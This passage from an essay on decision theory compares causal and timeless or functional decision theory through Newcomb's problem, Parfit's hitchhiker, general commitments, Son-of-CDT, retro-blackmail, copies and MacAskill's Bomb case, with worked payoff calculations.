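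*f* × $900,000 + (1 − *f*) × $101,000 = $101,000 + $799,000*f*.

| Share foreseen (*f*) | Committed causal agent | Timeless agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $101,000 | $900,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.3 | $340,700 | $900,000 | $559,300 |
| 0.6 | $580,400 | $900,000 | $319,600 |
| 0.9 | $820,100 | $900,000 | $79,900 |
| 1 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

Each percentage point of foresight (*f*) is worth $7,990. Nobody knows what *f* would be for a real agent, but the timeless agent earns more on average as long as *f* is less than 1.

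### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky uses a case from Parfit to show that one person can have an ordinary reason to predict another. The case answers a causal decision theorist who might dismiss these problems as artificial because superhuman predictors with boxes of money don't exist. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and only one other driver passes. He has no money with him, so he promises her a large reward when they reach his home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he knows that paying her once he is home will only leave him worse off. The driver can tell that he won't pay, so she leaves him there.

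In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol, and she wants $100 for it. She makes $80 if the man pays and loses $20 if he doesn't, so she can expect to profit from stopping if the chance that he will pay is above one in five. She isn't judging his character or his theory of rational choice.

Let *V* be the dollar value of the rescue to the man, *a* the probability that the driver rescues someone who will pay, and *b* the probability that she rescues someone who won't. People who pay receive an average of *a*(*V* − $100), and people who don't pay receive an average of *bV*. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, those who pay do better on average whenever *V* is above $112.50. If the man values his rescue at $1,000,000, the averages are $899,910 and $100,000. Yet once he is safely home, the causal formula counts only the $100 he would lose by paying.

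Yudkowsky argues that the driver doesn't have to be a good judge of character for this to matter. He says CDT gives a quantitatively poor answer even if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions to a degree of only 0.0001. For the man who values his rescue at $1,000,000, a difference in treatment of about that size is enough, since those who pay do better whenever *a* − *b* exceeds *a*/10,000.

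However, a slight ability to read people may make no difference to how they are treated. Suppose half of all stranded travellers would pay, and the driver's impression of a traveller is right 70% of the time. Someone who strikes her as untrustworthy still has a 30% chance of paying, which is above her threshold of one in five, so she rescues everybody. The travellers who don't pay keep their $100 and are still rescued. A weak signal changes the driver's decision only if she was already close to undecided. So Yudkowsky is right that the causal formula can leave something out even when people are hard to read, but the omission doesn't always lead to a worse choice.

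Parfit's traveller has warning, since he knows what is at stake before the driver decides. Under CDT he should bind himself to pay if he can, and she would then take him home, but he has no way to do so. To turn this into a problem without warning, suppose that he has fainted when the driver finds him, and that she is an old acquaintance who knows how he treats his debts. If she takes him home, he wakes up there and she asks for $100. By the time he learns that he was in danger, she has already decided, so an agent who follows CDT has no reason to pay unless paying has some further benefit. If she knows him well, she will have foreseen this and driven on.

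### Reputation and repeated dealings

Paying often has a further benefit. If the man doesn't pay, the driver may tell other people, who will then be less willing to help him. If paying $100 now earns him more than $100 worth of trust later, CDT recommends paying. This reply is especially useful against the argument from lack of warning, because an agent that protects its reputation in everyday dealings will still have it in situations it never imagined.

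Yudkowsky accepts that a causal agent can take one box for the same kind of reason. If the agent will meet the predictor again, and the predictor bases its predictions on past behaviour, taking one box today costs $1,000 but makes a full box more likely next time. This is worth doing if it raises the chance that the next box contains $1 million by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor uses only past behaviour, the situation is action-determined, and no agent can do better than one that follows CDT.

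But suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time regardless of what the agent did before. If an agent takes one box in each of the first five rounds and both boxes in the sixth, there is a 90% chance that the sixth opaque box was empty, whatever the agent chose earlier. A causal agent facing this predictor can't improve later predictions by taking one box now, so it takes both boxes every time.

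A last round creates another difficulty. If there are five rounds, a causal agent will take both boxes in the fifth, because there is no later prediction to influence. A predictor that understands this will leave the box empty in the fifth round whatever happened earlier. The agent then has nothing to gain by taking one box in the fourth round, and the predictor can foresee that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It holds even if nobody knows the number of rounds, provided everybody knows an upper limit. But it requires a predictor that reasons several steps ahead. If the agent took one box in each of the first four rounds, a predictor that only extrapolated from those rounds would fill the box in the fifth, and the agent would leave that round with $1,001,000.

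Reputation therefore protects a causal agent when other people will learn what it did and treat it accordingly. It doesn't help in a final or anonymous dealing, or when other people respond to signs the agent can't control. Suppose the agent foresees 60% of its problems, and concern for its reputation leads it to the right choice, with the same payoff, in half of the rest. The share it handles well rises to 80% and its average payoff to $740,200, which is still $159,800 less than the timeless agent's.

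### Reena and the "great commitment"

A stronger reply is that the causal agent can make one commitment that covers every problem of this sort, including those it hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky himself describes such an agent, Reena, a causal agent who can keep her resolutions. If someone tells her that she will face a decision-determined problem but not which one, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in her place. If she thinks such a problem might come without notice, she can resolve now to do what Gloria would do on every problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. On action-determined problems, Gloria already makes the same choices as a causal agent. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself into Gloria by making this resolution.

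Reena can reach this resolution by purely causal reasoning, because a resolution made before a prediction helps to cause that prediction. As long as the predictor studies her after she makes the resolution, she averages $900,000 in Newcomb's problem, even if it arrives without warning. In terms of the earlier calculation, her *f* is 1 for all these problems.

A recent forum essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, proposes a similar step and calls it the "great commitment". It begins with a blackmailer who can predict people almost perfectly and threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless his victim pays him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. He would therefore not have threatened someone who had already committed never to pay. The essay suggests committing at once, and in general, to doing whatever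 it would have been good to be committed to, and working out later exactly what that means.

The essay applies this to the hitchhiker. Once rescued, he stands at a cash machine in the city and wishes he could keep the $1,000 he promised. He realises that he would have committed himself to paying if he had thought of it in advance, so the great commitment covers the case, and he pays. An agent with this one resolution therefore refuses to pay the blackmailer but pays the driver, without having to list either case beforehand. According to the essay, anyone who makes this commitment effectively follows functional decision theory, the successor to TDT in which an agent chooses the output of their decision function that would have the best results.

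If Reena's resolution works, the argument from lack of warning fails against any causal agent that adopted the resolution in time. Whether it works depends on how many cases it covers, whether an agent can bind itself so broadly, and whether the resolution has any content that doesn't come from the timeless theory.

### Covering cases that nobody has listed

A rule can apply to cases that nobody thought of when making it. Someone who resolves never to lie only needs to recognise a lie when she is about to tell one, whatever questions people ask her. Similarly, Reena has to recognise when a problem falls under her resolution, which means finding out how the other party will treat her and what that treatment depends on.

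Yudkowsky's wording makes the resolution narrower than it first appears. Parfit's hitchhiker is not strictly decision-determined, because the driver is influenced by facts beyond the traveller's decision-type, such as how easily the traveller blushes or whether the traveller wrongly expects to pay. Yudkowsky says that Gloria would call her rule "not applicable" here unless the driver were an ideal predictor. Taken literally, a resolution to do what Gloria would do gives Reena no guidance in the most realistic case Yudkowsky discusses. He describes such cases as contaminated by dependence on decisions, and he wanted TDT to handle them too.

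The great commitment has a wider scope, since it applies wherever some commitment would have been good to have. But even with this wording, it can't secure everything that a specific commitment could. In a case that Yudkowsky calls the Alphabetical Box, an agent chooses between box A and box B, and box A contains a million dollars only if a predictor expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. Suppose an agent doesn't qualify if it picks A because it has calculated that A pays best. An agent with advance warning could install a rule that picks the alphabetically first box when the time comes. But an agent with only the great commitment has to work out on the spot which commitment would have been good, so its choice still rests on a calculation, and box A is empty.

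This doesn't give the timeless agent an advantage, because it would be calculating too. Yudkowsky regards the case as unfair, since the predictor rewards a way of thinking rather than a choice. But the case does show that a general resolution is not always equivalent to the specific commitments it replaces.

Both resolutions also require some foresight. Reena may never have heard of boxes or deserts, but she must have thought, in general terms, that someone could respond to a choice before she makes it. The great commitment requires less, since the agent only has to realise that it may one day wish it had committed itself to something. An agent that has never thought of even this won't make either resolution. Gloria doesn't need to have thought of any of this beforehand, because she looks for the best decision-type only once she faces a problem.

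### Binding oneself so broadly

Yudkowsky simply assumes that Reena can keep her resolution. This is reasonable for a program that can rewrite its own code, since it can replace its old rule with a new one. A person would find it harder. Most commitment devices work on a particular act. A lock keeps someone away from the transparent box, and a contract fines her for failing to pay a particular debt. To cover cases that nobody can describe yet, she would need something like a trustee who holds her savings, judges each new situation, and fines her for breaking the general rule. The trustee would have to learn the facts in time and understand them as well as she does.

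Without a trustee, she has only her own resolution, and Kavka's doubt about the toxin applies to it. On his view, she can't easily intend to pass up $1,000 in a situation she hasn't pictured. Making the resolution general doesn't give her a causal reason to carry it out in the particular case.

The commitment-theory essay replies that people bind themselves all the time. Someone tells herself in the evening to get up early, and that alone gets her out of bed in the morning, even if she doesn't feel like it. Brains are physical systems, so a thought now can change what a person does later. The essay describes the great commitment as a lasting psychological change, something like a sense of loyalty to one's past self.

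This is good evidence that resolutions influence behaviour, but getting up early is an easier case than leaving the visible $1,000 behind. The early riser will probably be glad by lunchtime that she got up, so keeping her resolution meets Bratman's no-regret condition. Leaving the money doesn't meet that condition, and someone who leaves it has to rely only on loyalty to the resolution.

The essay tests this loyalty with an extreme example adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, now dead, left two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. The right-hand box sets off a harmless glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take it on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise holds a real bomb that will burn the agent to death. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion such cases. The agent looks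 into the left-hand box and sees a real bomb.

Before the prediction, committing to the left-hand box would have meant a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, and committing to the right-hand box would have meant almost certain hours of cleaning. Someone who considers death by burning less than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning would have committed to the left-hand box. The great commitment therefore requires her to take that box even with the bomb in it. The essay accepts this conclusion and says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when their life is at stake.

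A resolution that people keep only some of the time still has value. If Reena would carry hers out in 70% of Newcomb problems, and the predictor is right 90% of the time about each, she averages 0.7 × $900,000 + 0.3 × $101,000 = $660,300. She might also make an exception for anything that would kill her. With the two bombs, she would then have to spend a few hours cleaning, but the exception wouldn't affect whether she pays $100 to a driver who has brought her home. A person who can't bring herself to make the great commitment in full could get most of its benefits from a more limited one, if she would keep it.

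### Where the resolution gets its content

Reena can resolve to copy Gloria without borrowing her answers from TDT, because Gloria's rule requires only a list of decision-types and the average payoff for each. Anyone can work these out for Newcomb's problem without thinking of an agent as setting the output of a computation. For decision-determined problems, then, the content of Reena's resolution doesn't depend on TDT. The resolution runs into difficulty with problems that are not strictly decision-determined, because Gloria's rule gives no answer to them.

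A causal agent could fill this gap with its own formula, without using the timeless theory. When a problem arrives, it imagines having made a resolution before the other party formed any expectation about the agent. It calculates the causal expected utility of each resolution it might have made, then carries out the best one. This leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to refuse to pay the blackmailer. In the hitchhiker's case, with the driver who treats 90% of people correctly, it pays the driver if the rescue is worth more than $112.50.

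An agent that follows this procedure acts much like a timeless agent, since when a problem arrives it works out what it would have been good to be committed to. But it does so only because it once resolved to, whereas the timeless agent needs no earlier resolution. The two may also disagree about other agents that reason similarly. If Reena's resolution would not cause a similar agent to do anything, the resolution gets no credit under the causal formula for what that agent does. The essay treats how to reason about similar but not identical agents as a separate question from commitment, so making the great commitment doesn't settle it.

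The essay also acknowledges that its instruction to do whatever it would have been good to be committed to is true almost by definition, and that it leaves a general account of what this includes for later. It suggests that much of the technical work on alternatives to CDT is an attempt to supply that account.

Economists have studied a similar way of leaving details for later. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) consider two parties who want to sign a contract but can't yet describe the good they will trade. In a simple example, the right good will be worth a known sum to the buyer, and any other good will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller name a good later, which the buyer can then take for that sum or refuse without paying, so the seller can make a sale only by naming the right one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, being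 unable to describe events in advance need not leave the parties worse off. The parties must be able to assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, they must both learn what has happened, and a court must be able to check which actions are feasible. The ideal contract must also treat two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect the parties' preferences. Finally, the parties must be unable to renegotiate, or else be averse to risk and able to pay large penalties. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, admits that people may not be able to forecast their payoffs so well, and Hart and Moore replied to the theorem in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model in which contracts remain incomplete. Reena's resolution resembles such a contract because it specifies how to rank payoffs and leaves the acts to be filled in later.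 She doesn't even have to forecast the payoffs, since she can wait until she meets the problem. But the contract works because each party can challenge the other's claims and a court can enforce the result, whereas Reena has to decide for herself whether a new problem falls under her resolution, when she would gain $1,000 by deciding that it doesn't.

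## Predictions and copies made before the commitment

Suppose Reena can make a resolution that covers every problem of the relevant kind, keep it, and judge honestly when it applies. Her resolution still has no effect on the opinions people formed by studying her before she made it. A causal agent values a resolution only for its effects, so it has no reason to extend the resolution to people who predict its behavior from what they learned before it made the resolution.

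### Wanting a different decision procedure

Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent that uses it wishes for a different one. An agent that wants its later self to choose differently also wants its later self to use a different procedure, so any procedure that leads an agent to disagree with its later self is reflectively inconsistent.

The draft article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, from the reference site Arbital, gives an example. Before the predictor arrives, a causal agent pays an assistant $100 to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the visible $1,000 behind. After the prediction, the agent unexpectedly gets a chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away. It does so even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It then takes both boxes and goes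 home with $800.

Yudkowsky doesn't treat every case of reflective inconsistency as a fault. If a superintelligence threatened to wipe out an agent's species unless the agent started choosing by alphabetical order, any sensible agent would want to switch. An agent could also be reflectively consistent for a trivial reason, such as valuing CDT for its own sake above any amount of money. He claims that a causal agent that cares only about the money and expects to face Newcomb's problem would prefer some other procedure to CDT. He leaves open which procedure it would like best.

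### Rewriting the procedure at 7 a.m.

Arbital takes up that question with a program that follows CDT and, at 7 a.m., gains the power to rewrite its own decision procedure. It will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. Some predictors will base their forecasts on a scan of the program at 6 a.m., and others on a scan at 8 a.m. At 7 a.m. the program must decide what its later self should do in each case.

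The 8 a.m. scan will pick up whatever the program writes at 7 a.m., so an instruction to take one box works like any other commitment made before the prediction. With a 90% accurate predictor, writing "take one box" has an expected payoff $799,000 higher than writing "take both", so the program writes "take one box".

Nothing the program writes at 7 a.m. can change what the 6 a.m. scan recorded. For predictors that rely on this scan, the program is in the same position as a causal agent standing in front of the boxes. An instruction to take both boxes is worth $1,000 more than an instruction to take only the opaque one, however likely the opaque box is to be full. So the program adds an exception telling its later self to take both boxes whenever the prediction comes from the 6 a.m. scan.

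The 6 a.m. scan shows that the program follows CDT and will soon be able to rewrite itself. A good predictor can work out from this that the program will write the exception, so it usually leaves the box empty. The program can foresee this and expects only about $101,000 from these predictions, but it still writes the exception because leaving it out would be worth $1,000 less.

The two predictors may be equally good at forecasting what the program will do at 9 a.m. The program treats them differently because its rewrite helps cause only the forecast based on the later scan.

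The same reasoning applies to copies. If someone copies the program after 7 a.m., both copies run the new procedure the program wrote, so writing "cooperate" makes both cooperate and each gets 3 instead of 1. If someone copies the program at 6 a.m., each copy can rewrite itself at 7 a.m., and both will write the same thing. But neither causes the other to write it, so defecting still dominates, and each writes "defect" and gets 1.

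Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that a causal agent would choose for its future self. According to Arbital, if the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m., Son-of-CDT treats correlations formed after that time as TDT does and earlier ones as CDT does. (Arbital uses "logical decision theory" for the family of theories that includes TDT and FDT.) The table compares a program that keeps CDT, one that rewrites itself at 7 a.m., and one that followed TDT all along. The dollar figures are averages with a 90% accurate predictor, and the copies' payoffs are in utility.

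| | CDT | Son-of-CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the rewrite | $101,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the rewrite | $101,000 | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copying after the rewrite | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, copying before the rewrite | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The program can write a general rule at 7 a.m., as Reena does, without knowing which problems it will face. Its poor results with earlier scans and copies therefore don't come from a failure to foresee those problems.

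### What counts as earlier

In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the agent acts as if it controls only things that are both correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. A predictor who looks at 8 a.m. but reads a backup saved at 6 a.m., before the agent was created, therefore counts as an earlier predictor. The agent also doesn't act as if it controls the choices of a twin built next year from the same original plans by people its creation didn't affect.

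*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case called retro-blackmail, in which an agent cannot rewrite its own code early enough to help. A researcher who has read the agent's original source code can release a virus, but will only do so if confident that the agent will pay to stop it. Suppose the virus would cost the agent $150 million and the researcher would demand $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million, so a causal agent pays.

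A causal agent won't rewrite itself beforehand to refuse, so it remains a profitable target. One argument for rewriting is that the researcher is predicting what the original code will lead to. If that code leads to a rewrite that refuses, the researcher will foresee this and won't release the virus. But a causal agent doesn't count this as a benefit of rewriting, because nothing it does now can change its original code or what the researcher infers from it. To the agent, rewriting seems only to risk losing $150 million instead of $100 million.

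The agent would refuse the rewrite even if it could make it before the researcher obtained the code. The researcher will read the original version no matter when the agent acts, so any rewrite comes too late to affect the prediction. The paper concludes that self-modifying systems resembling CDT would not arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure.

Once an agent has become Son-of-CDT, it has no reason to move the boundary. Suppose it became Son-of-CDT at 7 a.m. and considers creating a successor at noon. A successor that treated noon as its starting point would lose the benefit of taking one box when the predictor had scanned the program between 7 a.m. and noon. Moving the boundary back to 6 a.m. would bring no benefit that Son-of-CDT recognises. In Arbital's account, every later successor therefore inherits the original moment.

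In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies more generally which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself. He says that these properties "tile", and gives basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's rule that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account.

Arbital considers the special moment a defect in CDT as a theory of rational choice. A causal theorist needs one account of rational decisions and a separate, more complicated account of the procedure that a rational agent would force on its future self. Arbital compares this to a theory of evidence that works normally except that one must believe everything Fred from accounting says. But simplicity and stability aren't enough to make a theory right. Arbital admits that always choosing the alphabetically first option is a simple rule, and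 that an agent following it would choose to keep it, since "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical".

### What the exception costs

Suppose a causal agent has made a general resolution with an exception for earlier predictions, and always keeps it. Let *g* be the share of its Newcomb problems in which the prediction rests entirely on information from before the resolution. If the agent can tell which problems these are, it averages

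(1 − *g*) × $900,000 + *g* × $101,000 = $900,000 − $799,000*g*.

The remaining loss per problem, compared with a timeless agent, averages *g* × $799,000, where *g* is the fraction of predictions made before the resolution. This is $79,900 if *g* is 0.1 and $7,990 if *g* is 0.01.

At *g* = 0.1, the agent calculates that the exception is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 per problem. It leaves out the $79,900 because it doesn't consider the empty boxes an effect of the exception.

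Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that Reena, by making her fully general resolution, "transforms herself wholly into Gloria". This is correct if she makes the resolution as he words it, because that resolution covers every decision-determined problem she ever encounters, whenever the prediction was made. But in his account she reasons "in advance of the Predictor's move", and this timing gives her a causal motive to resolve. If all the predictions she will ever face come after her resolution, an exception for earlier predictions would never apply, and CDT gives her no reason to include one. If she thinks some may have come earlier, and adding the exception has no downside, CDT recommends adding it. She then becomes Gloria only for predictions that her resolution can influence.

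Two commenters discuss a similar case under Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay on choosing as if one could influence events that one's acts don't cause. Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT who commit to taking one box if they ever meet a predictor. They then extend the commitment to the whole class of such problems and, after some mathematics, arrive at something close to TDT without ever doubting CDT. dxu replies that the pair would still take both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before their conversation, even if it could foresee how the conversation would end.

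Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, describes a causal agent as gradually ceasing to care about everything its acts can no longer affect. Becoming Son-of-CDT stops this process but doesn't restore the concern the agent has already lost. The program in Arbital's example would therefore do worse if it waited until 8:30 a.m. to rewrite itself, because it would then treat the 8 a.m. scan as settled too.

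An agent that can't tell when the predictor got its information will often escape the loss altogether. Suppose it has to write a single instruction for all its Newcomb problems. Compared with "take both", the instruction "take one box" gains an average of $799,000 when the information comes later and costs $1,000 when it came earlier. "Take one box" is therefore better if

(1 − *g*) × $799,000 > *g* × $1,000,

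which is true as long as *g* is below 99.875%. An earlier predictor can foresee that the agent will take one box and will usually fill the box, so the agent averages $900,000 from these predictors as well. It gets this money even though its calculation gave the instruction no credit for it.

The loss of *g* × $799,000 therefore applies only to predictions that the agent is almost certain came before its resolution. It also disappears if the exception takes too much effort to include. At *g* = 0.1, a causal agent would leave the exception out if that effort were worth more than $100 per problem.

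### Would a causal agent choose a timeless successor outright?

People discussing Son-of-CDT on online forums have disagreed about whether a causal agent would want the exception at all. One of them imagined a CDT program whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which can hand over control to either Son-of-CDT or a fully timeless successor. The timeless successor would do better in Newcomb problems where the prediction was made before the handover, and could use the extra money to make more paperclips. So it seems that a causal agent should choose the timeless successor.

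This depends on what the predictor does after the handover. If it examines the new program before filling the box, the choice of successor can cause the box to be full. But Son-of-CDT would also take one box from that predictor, because the predictor's information comes from after the handover, so the two successors do equally well. If the predictor relies on its old scan, the choice of successor can't affect the box, and the causal formula values Son-of-CDT at $1,000 more than the timeless successor. The formula doesn't favour the timeless successor in either case. The person who proposed the example later agreed that they had assumed the predictor would update its prediction after the handover.

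Another participant argued that a predictor examining the program at 6:59 a.m. would know that it was about to become timeless and would take one box from then on. Such a predictor would fill the box. But at 7 a.m. the program is still deciding whether to become timeless, and a causal agent treats the 6:59 prediction as fixed whatever it decides. The program would already have to reason like a timeless agent to choose the rewrite because it correlates with a favourable earlier prediction.

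The participants also made different assumptions about the program's control over its successor. A program that can write its successor line by line will include the exception. If it can choose only between plain CDT and plain TDT, it faces the same calculation as an agent that can't tell when a prediction was made, and it chooses TDT as long as fewer than 99.875% of the predictions came earlier. An earlier predictor can foresee this choice and fill the box, so having less control over its successor leaves the program with more money.

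The result may also change if the earlier predictor works by simulation. Neal argued that an agent in front of the boxes might be the predictor's simulation of it, and the same could be true of a program rewriting itself at 7 a.m. Suppose the predictor ran a perfect simulation, and the program cares about how much money the real program will get. Let *s* be the probability it assigns to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, writing "take one box" for this case causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the real program, writing this costs $1,000. Leaving out the exception is therefore better if

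*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

or if *s* is greater than 1 in 1,001.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether uncertainty of this kind could lead a causal agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. A predictor could work without simulating anyone, by proving a theorem about the program's code or relying on the program's past behaviour. The paper considers the suggestion that the agent should still think it might be an entity in the predictor's mind in such cases. This would remove the exception in many more cases. But if the agent knows that the predictor ran no simulation, it is hard to see what evidence it has that it might be such an entity.

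### How often earlier correlations matter

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* argues that the problem doesn't matter for human beings, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough. To treat people differently, a predictor would have to distinguish between someone who will make the great commitment with an exception for earlier predictions and someone who will adopt FDT in full, and these two people behave almost identically.

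This is convincing for most dealings between people. Suppose the stranded man made a general resolution last year, and the driver who finds him is an old friend. Her opinion of him may go back decades, but it would probably be the same whether or not his resolution made an exception for old friends. If so, the exception saves him $100 without making her any less likely to rescue him. Friends also keep revising their opinions of each other, so his recent character may still influence her decision, and that would give him a causal reason to have resolved to pay her.

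This argument is less convincing for computer programs. Someone with a program's original code can predict its behavior very closely, perhaps by running the code and watching what it does. The researcher in the retro-blackmail case needs only the code and an understanding of what it will lead to.

Copies can cause large losses even when no one makes a prediction. In Carlsmith's main example, the authorities make a perfect copy of a deterministic program that wants money only for itself, put the two far apart, and give them exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. If both send the money, each gets $1,000,000. But if they became Son-of-CDT after the copying, both take the $1,000, so each gets $999,000 less.

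Carlsmith thinks the argument for sending the money works equally well before and after the copying. The two programs will make the same choice in either case, so neither can take the $1,000 while the other sends $1,000,000. He doesn't think sending the money is an irrational act that would merely have been useful to commit to beforehand.

Dweomite objects that this proves too much. If the program that the authorities copied will take the $1,000, then both programs sending the money is just as impossible as only one of them sending it. Arbital answers this sort of objection by noting that only one output of a deterministic procedure is logically possible, so anyone weighing its options has to imagine some impossible outcomes. It argues that they should at least imagine them consistently. Someone who imagines that 91 is prime should imagine it being prime every time, not just some of the time.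 A causal theorist can reply, as Arbital acknowledges, that they are imagining a change in one physical event, not a different result of a computation.

People may also make similar choices because they share a culture, an education or a biological inheritance, and these usually predate any resolution. In Arbital's election example, Kang loses to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A causal agent who supports Kang and stayed at home calculates that voting would have given Kang 50,221. Suppose that 900 of Kang's supporters, including this one, stayed at home after reasoning in the same way. If they had all voted, Kang would have won with 51,120. TDT would count all 900 votes if these people were really running the same computation. Son-of-CDT would count only one, because its own creation did not cause the similarity.

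But real voters are not exact copies, and it is unclear how TDT should treat people who reason in similar ways. To apply TDT, one needs a causal model that shows which events depend on the agent's computation. According to Arbital, nobody has a general method for building such models, and it is doubtful that TDT can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. Kang needs 614 of the 900 votes to win, so the voter's decision would have to determine what about two-thirds of the others do.

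## Whether it is rational to keep a commitment one never made

A causal agent that learns about Newcomb's problem only after the prediction can work out which commitment it should have made, but it knows that it never made one. Causal decision theorists conclude that it should take both boxes, even if it regrets not having been warned. Yudkowsky concludes that it should take one box, as if it had committed to doing so before the prediction.

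### Acts, dispositions and decision procedures

People who disagree about this case are often answering different questions about the agent:

- Which act is best for it now?
- Which disposition is it best for it to have?
- Which decision procedure should someone install in it?

Taking both boxes is the best act by the causal formula. But one-boxers do better on average, so a defender of CDT can agree that theirs is the better disposition to have. For the same reason, an engineer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it should build a one-boxer. The defender only denies that the agent acts rationally when it later declines the extra $1,000.

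MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses chess to illustrate the difference between a standard and a procedure. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win should follow rules such as keeping the queen back early on. MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares praise FDT because agents who follow it get more utility, he takes them to be recommending a procedure, in which case FDT is not a rival to CDT. He also doubts that FDT would be the best procedure, since nobody can calculate expected utilities at every moment and people do better with rough rules of thumb. Abram Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that one can evaluate the output a procedure gives for one set of inputs, rather than the whole procedure, and that limits on computing power then matter much less.

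As Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, someone deciding what to program into a machine can ignore problems the machine will never meet, but a theory of ideal rational choice has to give the right answer even in those cases. The rarity of predictors like Newcomb's is therefore relevant to what to program, but it doesn't settle whether taking both boxes is rational.

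### "Why ain't you rich?"

Causal decision theorists and their critics both expect one-boxers to end up richer, so the critics ask how two-boxing can be the rational choice. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, traces the standard reply to Gibbard and Harper. If a good predictor richly rewards people for irrational choices, irrational people will get rich, and their wealth is no evidence that they chose well. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent, and an evidential theorist will answer that a choice which reliably attracts a large reward in advance is rational for that reason.

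James Joyce gives a fuller reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version of the problem, as quoted by Barnett, a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse, and nothing if he expected you to accept. He has tried this on two hundred people and predicted wrongly once.

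In Joyce's example, Rachel accepts the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene, now a millionaire, asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist correctly took her for someone who would accept, so her account was empty. She admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but only because she envies Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while her own were nothing and $1,000. She still thinks Irene should have taken the extra $1,000.

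Yudkowsky denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards only the choice, so someone who takes one box out of superstition gets the same million as someone who does so because of a theory. Causal theorists compare the predictor to a superintelligence that pays people to believe the sky is green, but that would be rewarding a state of mind. Yudkowsky also points out that the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case could regard stranded travellers as sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when she brings them home, and nobody would then accuse her of favouring irrationality.

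If the psychologist cares only about the choice, Irene's only advantage over Rachel was a choice that Rachel could also have made. This is a good answer to the charge that the psychologist pays people to be irrational, but it doesn't show that refusing on Monday would have made Rachel richer. The million wasn't in her account, so she would have gone home with nothing. She would have been a millionaire only if, on Friday, she had already been someone who was going to refuse.

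### Boxes the agent can see into

Gibbard and Harper turned the argument against evidential theorists with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, agents who take one box whatever they see still average $900,000, and agents who take both whatever they see average $101,000.

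A causal agent that has seen what is in both boxes takes both. So does an evidential agent, because its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. Evidential agents therefore end up as poor as causal agents, so anyone who uses the "why ain't you rich?" argument against CDT has to accept it against EDT too.

An agent that follows FDT takes one box, even when it can see the million inside. Schwarz explains the reasoning in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The agent asks what would be true if FDT recommended taking both boxes. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent would get only $1,000. The agent can see that the box is full, but it doesn't hold this fixed when it compares its options. One time in ten, it sees an empty box and leaves with nothing, although it could have taken $1,000.

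### Bomb

The earlier case of the glitter bomb and the real bomb is a variant of MacAskill's Bomb. In his original, the right-hand box is empty but costs $100 to take. The left-hand box again contains a deadly bomb if the predictor expected the agent to take the right-hand one, and she again makes one mistake in 10²⁴ cases. She predicted the choice by simulating the agent, and she left a note saying she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor.

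Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box even with a bomb in it has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × *D*, which is better than paying $100 if *D* is less than $10²⁶. If *D* is $10 million, the expected cost is only 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. An agent that follows FDT therefore takes the left-hand box even when it sees the bomb, and burns to death. An agent that follows CDT or EDT pays the $100.

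MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that an agent who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest one. FDT violates this principle. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose.

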